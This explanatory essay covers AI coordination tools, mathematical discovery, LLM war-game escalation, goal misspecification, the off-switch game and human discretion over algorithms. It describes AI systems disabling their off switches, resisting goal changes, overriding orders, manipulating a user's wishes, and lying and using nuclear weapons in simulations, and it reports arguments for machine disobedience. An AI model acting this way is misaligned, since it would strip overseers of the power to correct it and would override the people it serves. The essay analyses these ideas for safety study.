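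The second company then has to decide whether to keep its side of the bargain. Suppose it thought before the audit that there was a 10% chance the other company was cheating, and that the auditor catches 90% of cheats but also wrongly accuses 5% of honest companies. Of 1,000 such companies, 100 would cheat and the auditor would catch 90 of them. It would also accuse 45 of the 900 honest ones. An accusation would therefore raise the chance of cheating to 90/135, or 67%, and a clean report would lower it to 10/865, or about 1%.

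After a clean report, the second company would probably stay in the agreement. After an accusation, there would still be a one-in-three chance that its rival was honest. The second company might leave at once or ask human inspectors to investigate, depending on how much it feared being cheated and how much it would lose if the agreement collapsed. It would have to weigh those risks itself, because the auditor only estimates how likely cheating is.

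The second step is the weak point, because a company that meant to cheat would also try to hide the evidence, and the auditor might then catch far fewer than 90% of cheats. Forethought considers this one of the harder tools to build, because the most useful versions may need to be extremely reliable. More ambitious designs include tamper-resistant hardware and perhaps robots that visit offices and interview staff.

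### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence that AI can solve problems people have failed to solve, because experts agree on what counts as a solution and can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a system built on Google's LLM. The system attempted 700 problems that a public database listed as open, all from the more than a thousand left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It checked its own attempts and discarded most of them, and human experts then graded 200 of the rest. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős could not have intended, usually because the wording was loose. Only 13 addressed the real problem, and eight of those problems already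 had published solutions that the database had missed. The other five solutions seemed to be new, which is 0.7% of the problems attempted. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, rather than because they were hard.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports a much higher success rate on a different kind of task. The system uses an LLM to write programs that construct mathematical objects, scores each result automatically, and has the LLM improve the best programs. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. In one case, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in 11-dimensional space, one more than the previous record. A computer can check such an arrangement quickly. But beating a record does not prove that the new result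 is the best possible, so this 20% is not comparable with the 0.7% for the Erdős problems.

Both sets of results came from systems considerably weaker than current ones, so the figures are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what AI can do today.

Software can also check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question, and the 50 answers to misread questions suggest that this is worth doing.

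Success in mathematics makes it more plausible that advanced AI could find new drugs or solve engineering problems. It is weaker evidence that AI could solve political problems, because political solutions, unlike proofs, often require people to give something up and governments to agree.

### Common ground in divided groups

Researchers can't check a proposal for resolving a political disagreement against a correct answer, but they can ask the people involved whether they accept it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The researchers built it and tested it on small groups of people in Britain, with more than 5,000 participants across their experiments.

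Each member of a group first wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. An LLM used these opinions to draft several statements for the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, the LLM revised it, and the members voted on the result.

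For comparison, the researchers paid one member of each group to write statements in the mediator's place. Participants preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together, which did not happen in groups whose members only exchanged views. The machine's revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms rather than just restating the majority's view.

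The result is encouraging but modest. The 56% preference is close to an even split, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The machine did not check whether anyone's claims were true, so a group could have agreed on something false. The participants also lost nothing by agreeing, whereas a real agreement about immigration or taxes would leave some people worse off.

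*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method tried during a war. The researchers used LLMs to help 138 peace activists develop joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the final statements. The participants already worked for peace, so the result does not show how the public or government on either side would have responded. It does suggest that AI can help allies on opposite sides of a conflict agree on joint statements.

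### Simulated crises

The results are more worrying when LLMs make the decisions themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had LLMs run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Some simulations began peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at times, often in hard-to-predict ways. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

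A test of newer models was no more reassuring. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The models reasoned skilfully about one another and sometimes lied. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to further escalation more often than to retreat, and no model ever gave in.

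We can't tell how much of this behaviour came from the rules of the game unless people play it too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared LLMs with teams drawn from 214 national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The LLMs and the expert teams made broadly similar choices, but the LLMs could be more aggressive, and the LLMs' choices changed significantly with the details of the scenario.

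None of these experiments shows what an LLM would do in a real crisis. The models may have treated the exercise as a game or fiction, and their mistakes had no real consequences. The researchers also chose the crisis and the available actions. A system that advises a president or looks for a compromise has a different job from one that plays to win. Still, the models in Payne's games were good at strategy and used nuclear weapons anyway, so we should not assume that better strategic reasoning makes a crisis safer.

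### When ignorance is not the problem

Governments often fail because somebody benefits from the failure. 80,000 Hours gives the example of climate scientists, whose warnings governments ignored for decades. More accurate warnings from an AI system would not have changed who profits from oil or who pays for cutting emissions.

Supporters reply that coordination tools are meant for this sort of problem. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries often go to war because they can't share information or make promises that others will believe. Suppose two countries claim the same land, worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. The first can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the second 40 − 10 = 30, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70. They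 may fight anyway, because each exaggerates its strength to get a larger share, or because the weaker one fears that its rival will break the agreement later. A trusted AI system could estimate the odds from both sides' secret information and detect violations of the agreement, but it could not force either side to comply.

A mediator can achieve only so much while each side can lie about its position. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations private, unless somebody subsidises the deal or forces them to take part. Suppose the buyer and seller each value an object at between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely. The buyer values it more than the seller in half of all cases, but under the best possible procedure they trade only when the gap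 is at least 25, which happens in 28% of cases. The 44% of worthwhile deals that fail are the less valuable ones, so the procedure still captures 84% of the total possible gain. A more intelligent mediator could not recover the rest. Access to the parties' records might, because it would make lying harder, and so might repeated dealings, in which each side benefits from a reputation for honesty.

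The reply works best where everyone would gain from an agreement. If a coal company would lose from every effective climate policy, an AI system can't find one that benefits it. The system might work out how much compensation the company would accept, but a government would still have to raise the money and persuade voters to pay a coal company.

People who benefit from a failure may also block the tools that would expose it. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of faults in its Horizon computer system. Forethought argues that AI systems with continuous access to an institution's records could catch such scandals earlier by comparing its public claims with its records. It admits that this would probably require new laws and that the institutions might resist them.

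### Cliques, aggressors and whoever comes first

Tools that help people cooperate can also help a group act against everyone else. Companies could use confidential negotiation to fix prices, and officers could use it to plan a coup without first trusting one another. Forethought warns that such tools could help small groups take and keep power. An aggressor could also use tools for making binding commitments to make its threats more believable, and a society could use them to commit itself permanently to a choice it would later regret.

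80,000 Hours argues that few people set out to do harm. It thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, failing to foresee the consequences or missing a better compromise, and that good tools would reduce all three. It offers this as a guess. Even if it is right, the number of people who intend harm is a poor measure of the danger, because the harm from one group seizing control of a country could outweigh the good from thousands of successful negotiations.

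Its other answer is to spread the tools widely and to avoid building those that favour attackers. By default, it says, the most powerful people and organisations will have better technology than everyone else, so wide access would take deliberate work. This complicates the timing argument. If a government or company gets an excellent forecasting or negotiating system a year before its rivals, it could use that year to win lasting advantages. Speeding up development would not help the rivals unless they got the tool too.

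Wide access is also dangerous if most of the tools depend on the same few models, because the errors of a shared model do not average out. A person or AI system that manipulated one of those models could influence thousands of negotiations at once. Rival governments that relied on the same model might agree more easily, but they could also all accept its errors.

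## The case that the benefit depends on the system's goals

Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence quickly assumes that the system will aim to help. Many people who share his hopes think ensuring this is the hard part. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, writes in Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026) that AI could bring cheap expert-level diagnosis, abundant clean energy and teaching that adapts to each pupil, provided it stays under human control, shares human values and works within particular fields. He calls this "humanist superintelligence" and wants developers to avoid "at all costs" systems that can endlessly improve themselves and change their own purposes. He also admits that nobody yet has reassuring answers about how to control such systems.

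In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the difficulty to the way people have always built AI, which is to give a system a fixed objective and have it find the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, where everyone agrees on what winning means. Russell thinks it will become unworkable in the real world, because nobody can state what they want completely and correctly. He would instead build machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people.

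### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could have enormous skill of this kind and use all of it to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom therefore denies that we can rely on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out for itself what is good and then do it, as many people hope.

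One of Bostrom's examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning around this preference.

Some philosophers hold that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. If so, a superintelligence might become good by learning enough. Bostrom replies that understanding moral truths might take some faculty other than skill at planning, which a superintelligence could lack. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, an online essay, rejects this reply and argues that such truths would rule out many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. The disagreement depends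 on an unsettled question in moral philosophy, so a designer who is unsure of the answer can't rely on learning to make a superintelligence safe. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower claim that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly.

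The thesis concerns what is possible, so we can't infer from it which goals a real system is likely to have. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. LLMs complicate this because they learn a lot about human values from human writing, without anyone having to spell those values out. But a system can describe people's values accurately and still pursue something else, as a skilled con artist does.

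If the thesis is right, the evidence that formulas forecast better than experts is irrelevant to whether a more powerful forecaster would use its forecasts for our benefit. Bostrom also claims that systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, since almost any long-term goal gives a system reason to keep running and to prevent people from changing the goal. These subgoals would make a bad goal harder to correct.

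### What an objective leaves out

Most people who worry about wrong goals are thinking of a sensible but incomplete objective. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, imagines a household robot that cooks the cat because someone has asked it for a tasty, high-protein dinner and there is no meat in the house.

AI Impacts, a research group, quotes Russell's explanation for such results. If a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. A weak optimiser does little damage this way because it finds only small improvements. Better optimisation of a wrong objective tends to do more harm, because a strong optimiser searches further and the highest-scoring solution usually sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out.

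In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem to this effect. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The person can't list everything she cares about, so she gives the system a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes. The system then maximizes that proxy.

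Their example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The company values all four equally, and the squares of their levels cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and quality in the objective. The figures below show one possible outcome if no level can fall below zero.

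| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Variety | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps the company at first, because the company began with too little revenue and engagement, but then harms it and leaves it worse off than at the start. The last step is the most wasteful, since it adds about 0.1 to the score and takes almost 2 from the total. A less capable system that could not get past the second row would have served the company better.

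The omitted attributes fall to their minimums because the system can raise its score by trading them away. As long as it can still reduce variety, for example, it can use the freed space for slightly more revenue. The same reasoning applies to everything else the objective leaves out. This happens even if the objective doesn't penalize variety, because the system gains nothing by preserving it.

In the table, the losses stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that they can grow without limit under two conditions:

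- If one pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. This is typical where returns diminish, so that each further unit of revenue is worth less to the company or costs it more of something else.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low. A video service can make its users more miserable than they were before they joined, for instance.

When both conditions hold, pursuing an objective that leaves out any attribute eventually leads to ruin. When the first condition fails, a system can pursue some incomplete objectives indefinitely without ruin.

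The conclusion also fails if the system changes little outside its objective. If it could keep variety and well-being unchanged, every gain in its score would be a real gain. But designers would have to protect many things they have not managed to write down. Suleyman's preference for systems that work within one field may help, because a system that only reads scans has fewer ways to affect the rest of life.

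Another solution is regular correction. The person watches what happens and keeps changing the objective to cover whatever she now cares about most, or switches the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee steady improvement up to a point if they also assume that the system does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with the corrections. Without the assumption about waste, the safest policy in the model is to switch the system off at once and gain nothing. With both limited impact and regular correction, the model reaches the best possible state.

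The theorem applies to a system that relentlessly pursues a fixed objective. Developers who retrain a chatbot every few months in response to complaints are already correcting it regularly, if roughly, so the theorem does not predict disaster for them. It does suggest that they are vulnerable if people don't notice that something is disappearing until too much of it has gone, and the attributes that designers leave out are often the hardest to measure.

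Employers face a milder form of this problem, because no contract can cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that such gaps are fundamental, not merely the result of poor engineering. A builder whose contract says only that the kitchen must be ready by Friday still knows not to steal the neighbour's tiles. Human workers consider the consequences of doing what their community thinks is wrong, and the paper's main claim is that engineers will have to find a way for AI to do the same.

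### Mistake or preference?

A system could learn what people want by watching their choices instead of being given written objectives. This would be fairly simple if people always chose well. But the appeal of advanced AI is that it could correct people's errors, and a system that treats every choice as a true preference cannot recognize any choice as an error.

Suppose that Tom tells the AI assistant on his phone every morning that he wants to be asleep by midnight, and then watches videos until two. The assistant could block the video app at midnight. Whether it should depends on why Tom stays up, and several explanations fit everything he does:

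| What Tom wants | How he chooses | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Badly, because he finds it hard to stop | Block the app |
| Videos, and to sound responsible in the morning | Well | Leave the app alone |
| Nothing in particular | By habit | It makes no difference |
| The opposite of whatever he does | As badly as possible | Reverse all his choices |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, someone who wants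 to be poor could act exactly like someone who wants to be rich, if they were bad enough at becoming poor.

More observation does not help, because the problem remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. What Tom says in the morning doesn't settle it either, since speech is also behavior, and the assistant still has to decide whether he was sincere.

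Scientists who face many explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation of Tom has to generate his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. "Tom wants to do exactly what he does" and "Tom wants nothing and just behaves this way" each add only a line to this description. The explanation most of his friends would give is longer, because it has to specify how weak his will is, at what hours and for which kinds of video. Simplicity therefore favours explanations under which Tom never makes a mistake or has no wishes.

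Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also can't distinguish a set of wishes from its exact opposite. Reversing both what the person wants and how they pursue it leaves the behaviour the same, and the two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program.

The proof that the odd explanations are among the simplest assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the friends' explanation takes a single character. The claim that the friends' explanation is much longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, people offered more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people really want would have to explain such differences.

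Yet people judge one another's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. One such assumption is that what Tom asks for when he is rested counts for more than what he does when he is tired. This is plausible, but someone who thinks the late evening is Tom's only free time might reject it, and no further data about Tom would settle the disagreement. An LLM may well learn many of these assumptions from human writing. That could be very useful, but the LLM would then be judging Tom by common opinion, which may be wrong about him.

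Another possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and have worked out from his confident manner that he has the better hand. We could tell which it was if we could read the procedure in her head. To do that, we would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and nobody can yet read a brain in that way.

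### The off switch

If a system can't be sure what people want, it might do better to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a system has reason to let people stop it. A system that is certain of its objective normally has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell points out, it can't achieve the objective once it is switched off.

In their game, a robot has three options. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or announce what it would like to do and let a person decide whether to stop it. The robot's aim is to benefit the person, but it is not sure whether the action would. Tom's assistant is in this position at midnight. Suppose that blocking the app is worth +10 to him if staying up is a mistake, which has a probability of 0.6, and −10 if it is what he really wants, which has a probability of 0.4. Blocking the app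 without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, and Tom judges rightly with probability *p*, then he accepts a good block with probability *p* and wrongly accepts a bad one with probability 1 − *p*. Asking is worth

0.6 × *p* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10*p* − 4

Asking Tom is worth more than the 2 from blocking the app without permission only if *p*, the chance that he judges rightly, is above 0.6. If he always judges rightly, asking is worth 6, and the extra 4 comes entirely from the bad blocks he would stop. If the assistant asks in the middle of a video and he is therefore right only half the time, asking is worth 1, so the assistant should block the app without permission. If he is right 90% of the time at breakfast, asking him then is worth 5. A sensible assistant would therefore ask him in the morning whether to block the app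 that night.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always judges correctly, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it loses by doing so whenever it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good. If the switch were instead pressed at random, for example by lightning, it would give the robot no information and therefore no reason to wait.

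If the person can err, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the person's unreliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled people who reason imperfectly and again found that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

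Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. A system with no information about what Tom wants could not make useful suggestions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes a robot more likely to accept correction but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from whether the person presses the off switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide by itself. Tom's assistant could lock him out of the app and make decisions from his watch's sleep data without asking him.

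### A system that knows better

A bad order raises the same issue. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that obeys every order with one that uses the orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does whatever seems best. If the robot's model of the person is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average, and it does better unless the person always gives the best possible order. An obedient robot can't outperform the person who commands it. The more mistakes the person makes, the more disobedience can eventually help, although the robot learns more slowly because the orders are worse evidence.

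This result and the off-switch comparison both depend on the robot having a good model of what people value. Suppose Tom's assistant puts the probability that a block would help him at 0.95, when the true figure is still 0.6. Tom judges correctly 90% of the time.

| | Blocking without asking | Asking Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's estimate | 9 | 8.5 |
| True value | 2 | 5 |

The assistant blocks the app, and Tom loses 3 on average. In this example, a good block gains as much as a bad one loses, so the assistant asks Tom only if it estimates that he is more likely to be right than it is, which means an overconfident assistant will override almost anyone.

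Watching Tom's reactions may make this worse. Suppose that a block would help him on 60% of nights, and that he accepts it on 90% of those nights and 10% of the others, or 58% of all nights. An assistant that is certain a block always helps will count his refusals on the other 42% as mistakes. It will conclude that Tom is right 58% of the time, although he is right 90% of the time. It will then treat his refusals as evidence that he needs overriding, when they should have lowered its confidence that blocks always help.

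Milli and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations in which a person cared about ten features of each action. A robot whose model included irrelevant features still did better than an obedient one. But a robot whose model lacked some relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had followed orders. If Tom watches films at midnight with a brother who lives abroad, and his assistant takes account only of sleep and entertainment, no balance between those two would explain his refusals, so they would look like errors. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the damage comes from something the designers left out.

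A robot can sometimes detect that its model is incomplete. Milli and colleagues had one obey ten initial orders while checking how often it would have chosen the same action using its own model. If the model covers everything that matters, a robot of the kind they used should almost always agree with a person's first order. If the robot often disagreed, it concluded that something was missing and kept obeying. This recovered much of the loss. They recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience for now, but that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) agrees that machines should sometimes refuse, and adds that people should sometimes reject the refusal because machines can be wrong.

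Armstrong and Mindermann draw a darker conclusion from the case for disobedience. If a robot does best by ignoring some of an irrational person's orders, it might do better still by taking control away from the person. It could also change what the person wants. Suppose that serving Tom's present wishes as well as possible is worth 10. The assistant could instead train him to crave something that it can supply without limit. It gives only a 1% chance that this craving counts as what he truly wants, but satisfying it would then be worth 100, and his present wishes would suffer only slightly, falling from 10 to 9.5. The sum favours changing Tom:

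0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their mathematics does not yet contain any idea of self-determination, which is what most people would appeal to here.

All of these models describe idealised robots that calculate expected value. Experiments are needed to measure how often today's AI systems flatter their users, pursue the wrong target or act without permission.

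### What people would want if they knew more

If people's present choices are an unreliable guide, a system could aim at the choices they would make under better conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act on those wishes where they agreed. For Tom alone, it would work out what he would choose if he knew exactly how the lost sleep affected him and had plenty of time to think.

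A system that aims for what people would want if they were better informed has advantages over one with a written objective. Nobody has to list everything people value, and the system does not preserve today's moral errors for ever. A superintelligence that followed the wishes of people in 1700 as they stood might have made slavery permanent, whereas better-informed versions of those people might have rejected it.

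The obvious objection is that nobody can check the answer. A system could justify almost anything by claiming "you would agree with me if you knew what I know", because the better-informed person who could confirm or deny this does not exist. If Tom protests, the system can attribute his protest to ignorance. It would give the same explanation whether it was honest and right, honest and mistaken, or dishonest.

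There may also be no single answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions, and some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An improved Tom who read the medical research first might end up with different wishes from one who first spent a month talking to his brother. Whoever designs the extrapolation has to choose what Tom learns and in what order, and this again requires normative assumptions that observation cannot supply.

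The natural reply is that people can check such claims in small cases. The assistant could record a prediction that Tom, after a month of regular sleep, will want the block to stay. Someone else could then give Tom the facts, so that the assistant can't make its prediction come true by persuading him. Tom could try the month and give his verdict. After thousands of predictions about different people, we would know how often the system was right, as we do with a weather forecaster. People already accept such judgements from one another. A friend who takes a drunk man's car keys expects, usually correctly, that he will be grateful in the morning.

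Yudkowsky also proposed that the system should need much stronger evidence to act on people in ways they can't understand than to stop them from doing something they would predictably regret. This would limit the damage from a bad extrapolation, although wrongly stopping people can also do a lot of harm.

The reply works well for Tom's sleep, because Tom can say in a month whether the assistant was right. It works much less well for what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. Correct predictions about next month are weak evidence that a system can predict that, and by the time anyone could judge, the system might have changed the people judging.

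## The case for keeping human judgement

Suppose that a system has good aims and predicts better than any person. Many people would still want a judge to decide who goes to jail and a patient to decide whether to have surgery. They give four reasons, which often run together in debate:

- People may know something that the system does not.
- A forecast can't tell anyone what to aim for.
- The people whom a decision affects deserve reasons for it, and someone who answers for it.
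- People who stop deciding may lose the power to change course.

One can accept any of these and reject the rest, and they support different kinds of human control.

### The broken leg

Meehl, a leading promoter of formulas, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. In his 1954 book, an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. Any sensible person would see at once why this one matters and drop the prediction.

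People find too many "broken legs", cases where they think an exceptional fact justifies overruling a formula. Suppose that a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and that in 20 of the 200 it gets wrong, a doctor knows a fact that would correct it. If she overrules the formula only in those 20, the total rises to 820. But suppose she also overrules it in 100 other cases that look exceptional to her, and the formula was right in 80 of them. Those 100 decisions correct 20 errors and introduce 80, so the total falls to 760. She would have done better to follow the formula every time, even though she knew about the 20 real exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians make too many exceptions when they are free to depart from a formula.

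Few exceptions are as obvious as a broken leg. More often, an experienced person senses that something is wrong with a case but can't say exactly what. Kahneman distrusted such feelings, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who relied on them successfully. They agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

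A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, the best moves improve a player's chances, and she soon sees the results. Kahneman and Klein thought that medicine and firefighting were fairly regular too, but that the future price of a single share was close to unpredictable, so decades of watching shares would teach an investor little about how to predict it. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

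*Expertise*, a set of online teaching notes, points out that many of the experts who lost to Meehl's formulas failed one of these conditions. Bail judges are in an especially bad position because their feedback is lopsided. A judge who releases a dangerous man may read about it in the newspaper, but if she jails a harmless one, nothing happens that could show her the mistake.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

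The best evidence on whether people are right to make exceptions to an algorithm's recommendations comes from a large city on the US east coast, where bail judges receive such recommendations and may overrule them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one.

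A judge might overrule the algorithm simply because she is more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. She did better than the algorithm if fewer of the people she released missed a court date or were arrested again.

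Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to override it. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges, around six, beat the algorithm.

These judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar backgrounds and politics, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They differed in how they used other facts. The weaker judges gave too much weight to whether a defendant lived in another state, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs such as a threat to a witness. They also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release,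 although that arrest had almost no bearing on the new cases. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race, and the better ones to mental health, drug abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

In the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm that copied the judges did better than the judges. Angelova and colleagues built a similar algorithm, but the best judges in their study did better than it did, which suggests that those judges were adding useful information, while the others were adding noise.

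The shares depend on an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers extrapolated from judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores, and several methods gave similar answers. Without any such assumption, the data would fit anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

A policy of letting only the best judges overrule the algorithm would be hard to apply, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching all judges which additional facts matter. A court could also require judges to name the fact behind each exception, then check over many cases which kinds of exception turned out well.

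Discretion can also bring back prejudice. Kentucky introduced a risk score to get more people released, but judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Racial gaps widened, and releases did not rise overall. In favour of discretion, Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

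Even the success of the best judges may not be a lasting argument for human discretion. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so much of what the best judges knew was already on paper. The algorithm didn't use that information because it was a simple points scale. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), a model became better at predicting the best judges' decisions when the researchers gave it more facts from the reports. An LLM could read the whole report, but it would still lack whatever nobody writes down, such as a remark that a patient would make to a nurse she trusts but never to a machine.

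### Choosing what to aim for

Bail suits this kind of scoring because the law in that city gives judges a single aim, which is to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Sentencing has several aims. A judge may want to prevent further crimes, punish in proportion to guilt and give the offender a chance to reform.

In Virginia, young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed a risk score, but judges systematically departed from it. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many people also think they are less to blame because of their age. A judge may fully accept the forecast and still give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests. Her decision could be called an error only by showing that preventing crime matters more than blame, which data on reoffending cannot establish.

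Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's distinction between prediction and judgement fits this case well. A machine estimates the chance of another crime, and a person decides how bad that crime would be compared with another year in prison for the offender. But if a future system could also work out a woman's values from her letters and choices, and predict almost without error what she would conclude after careful thought, would there be anything left for her to do?

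Suppose a patient is unconscious and her doctors must decide whether to operate. Nobody can ask her, so the doctors, her son and an AI system are all trying to guess what she would want. If the system is right about such wishes 90% of the time and her son 70% of the time, the doctors have good reason to prefer the system's forecast to his.

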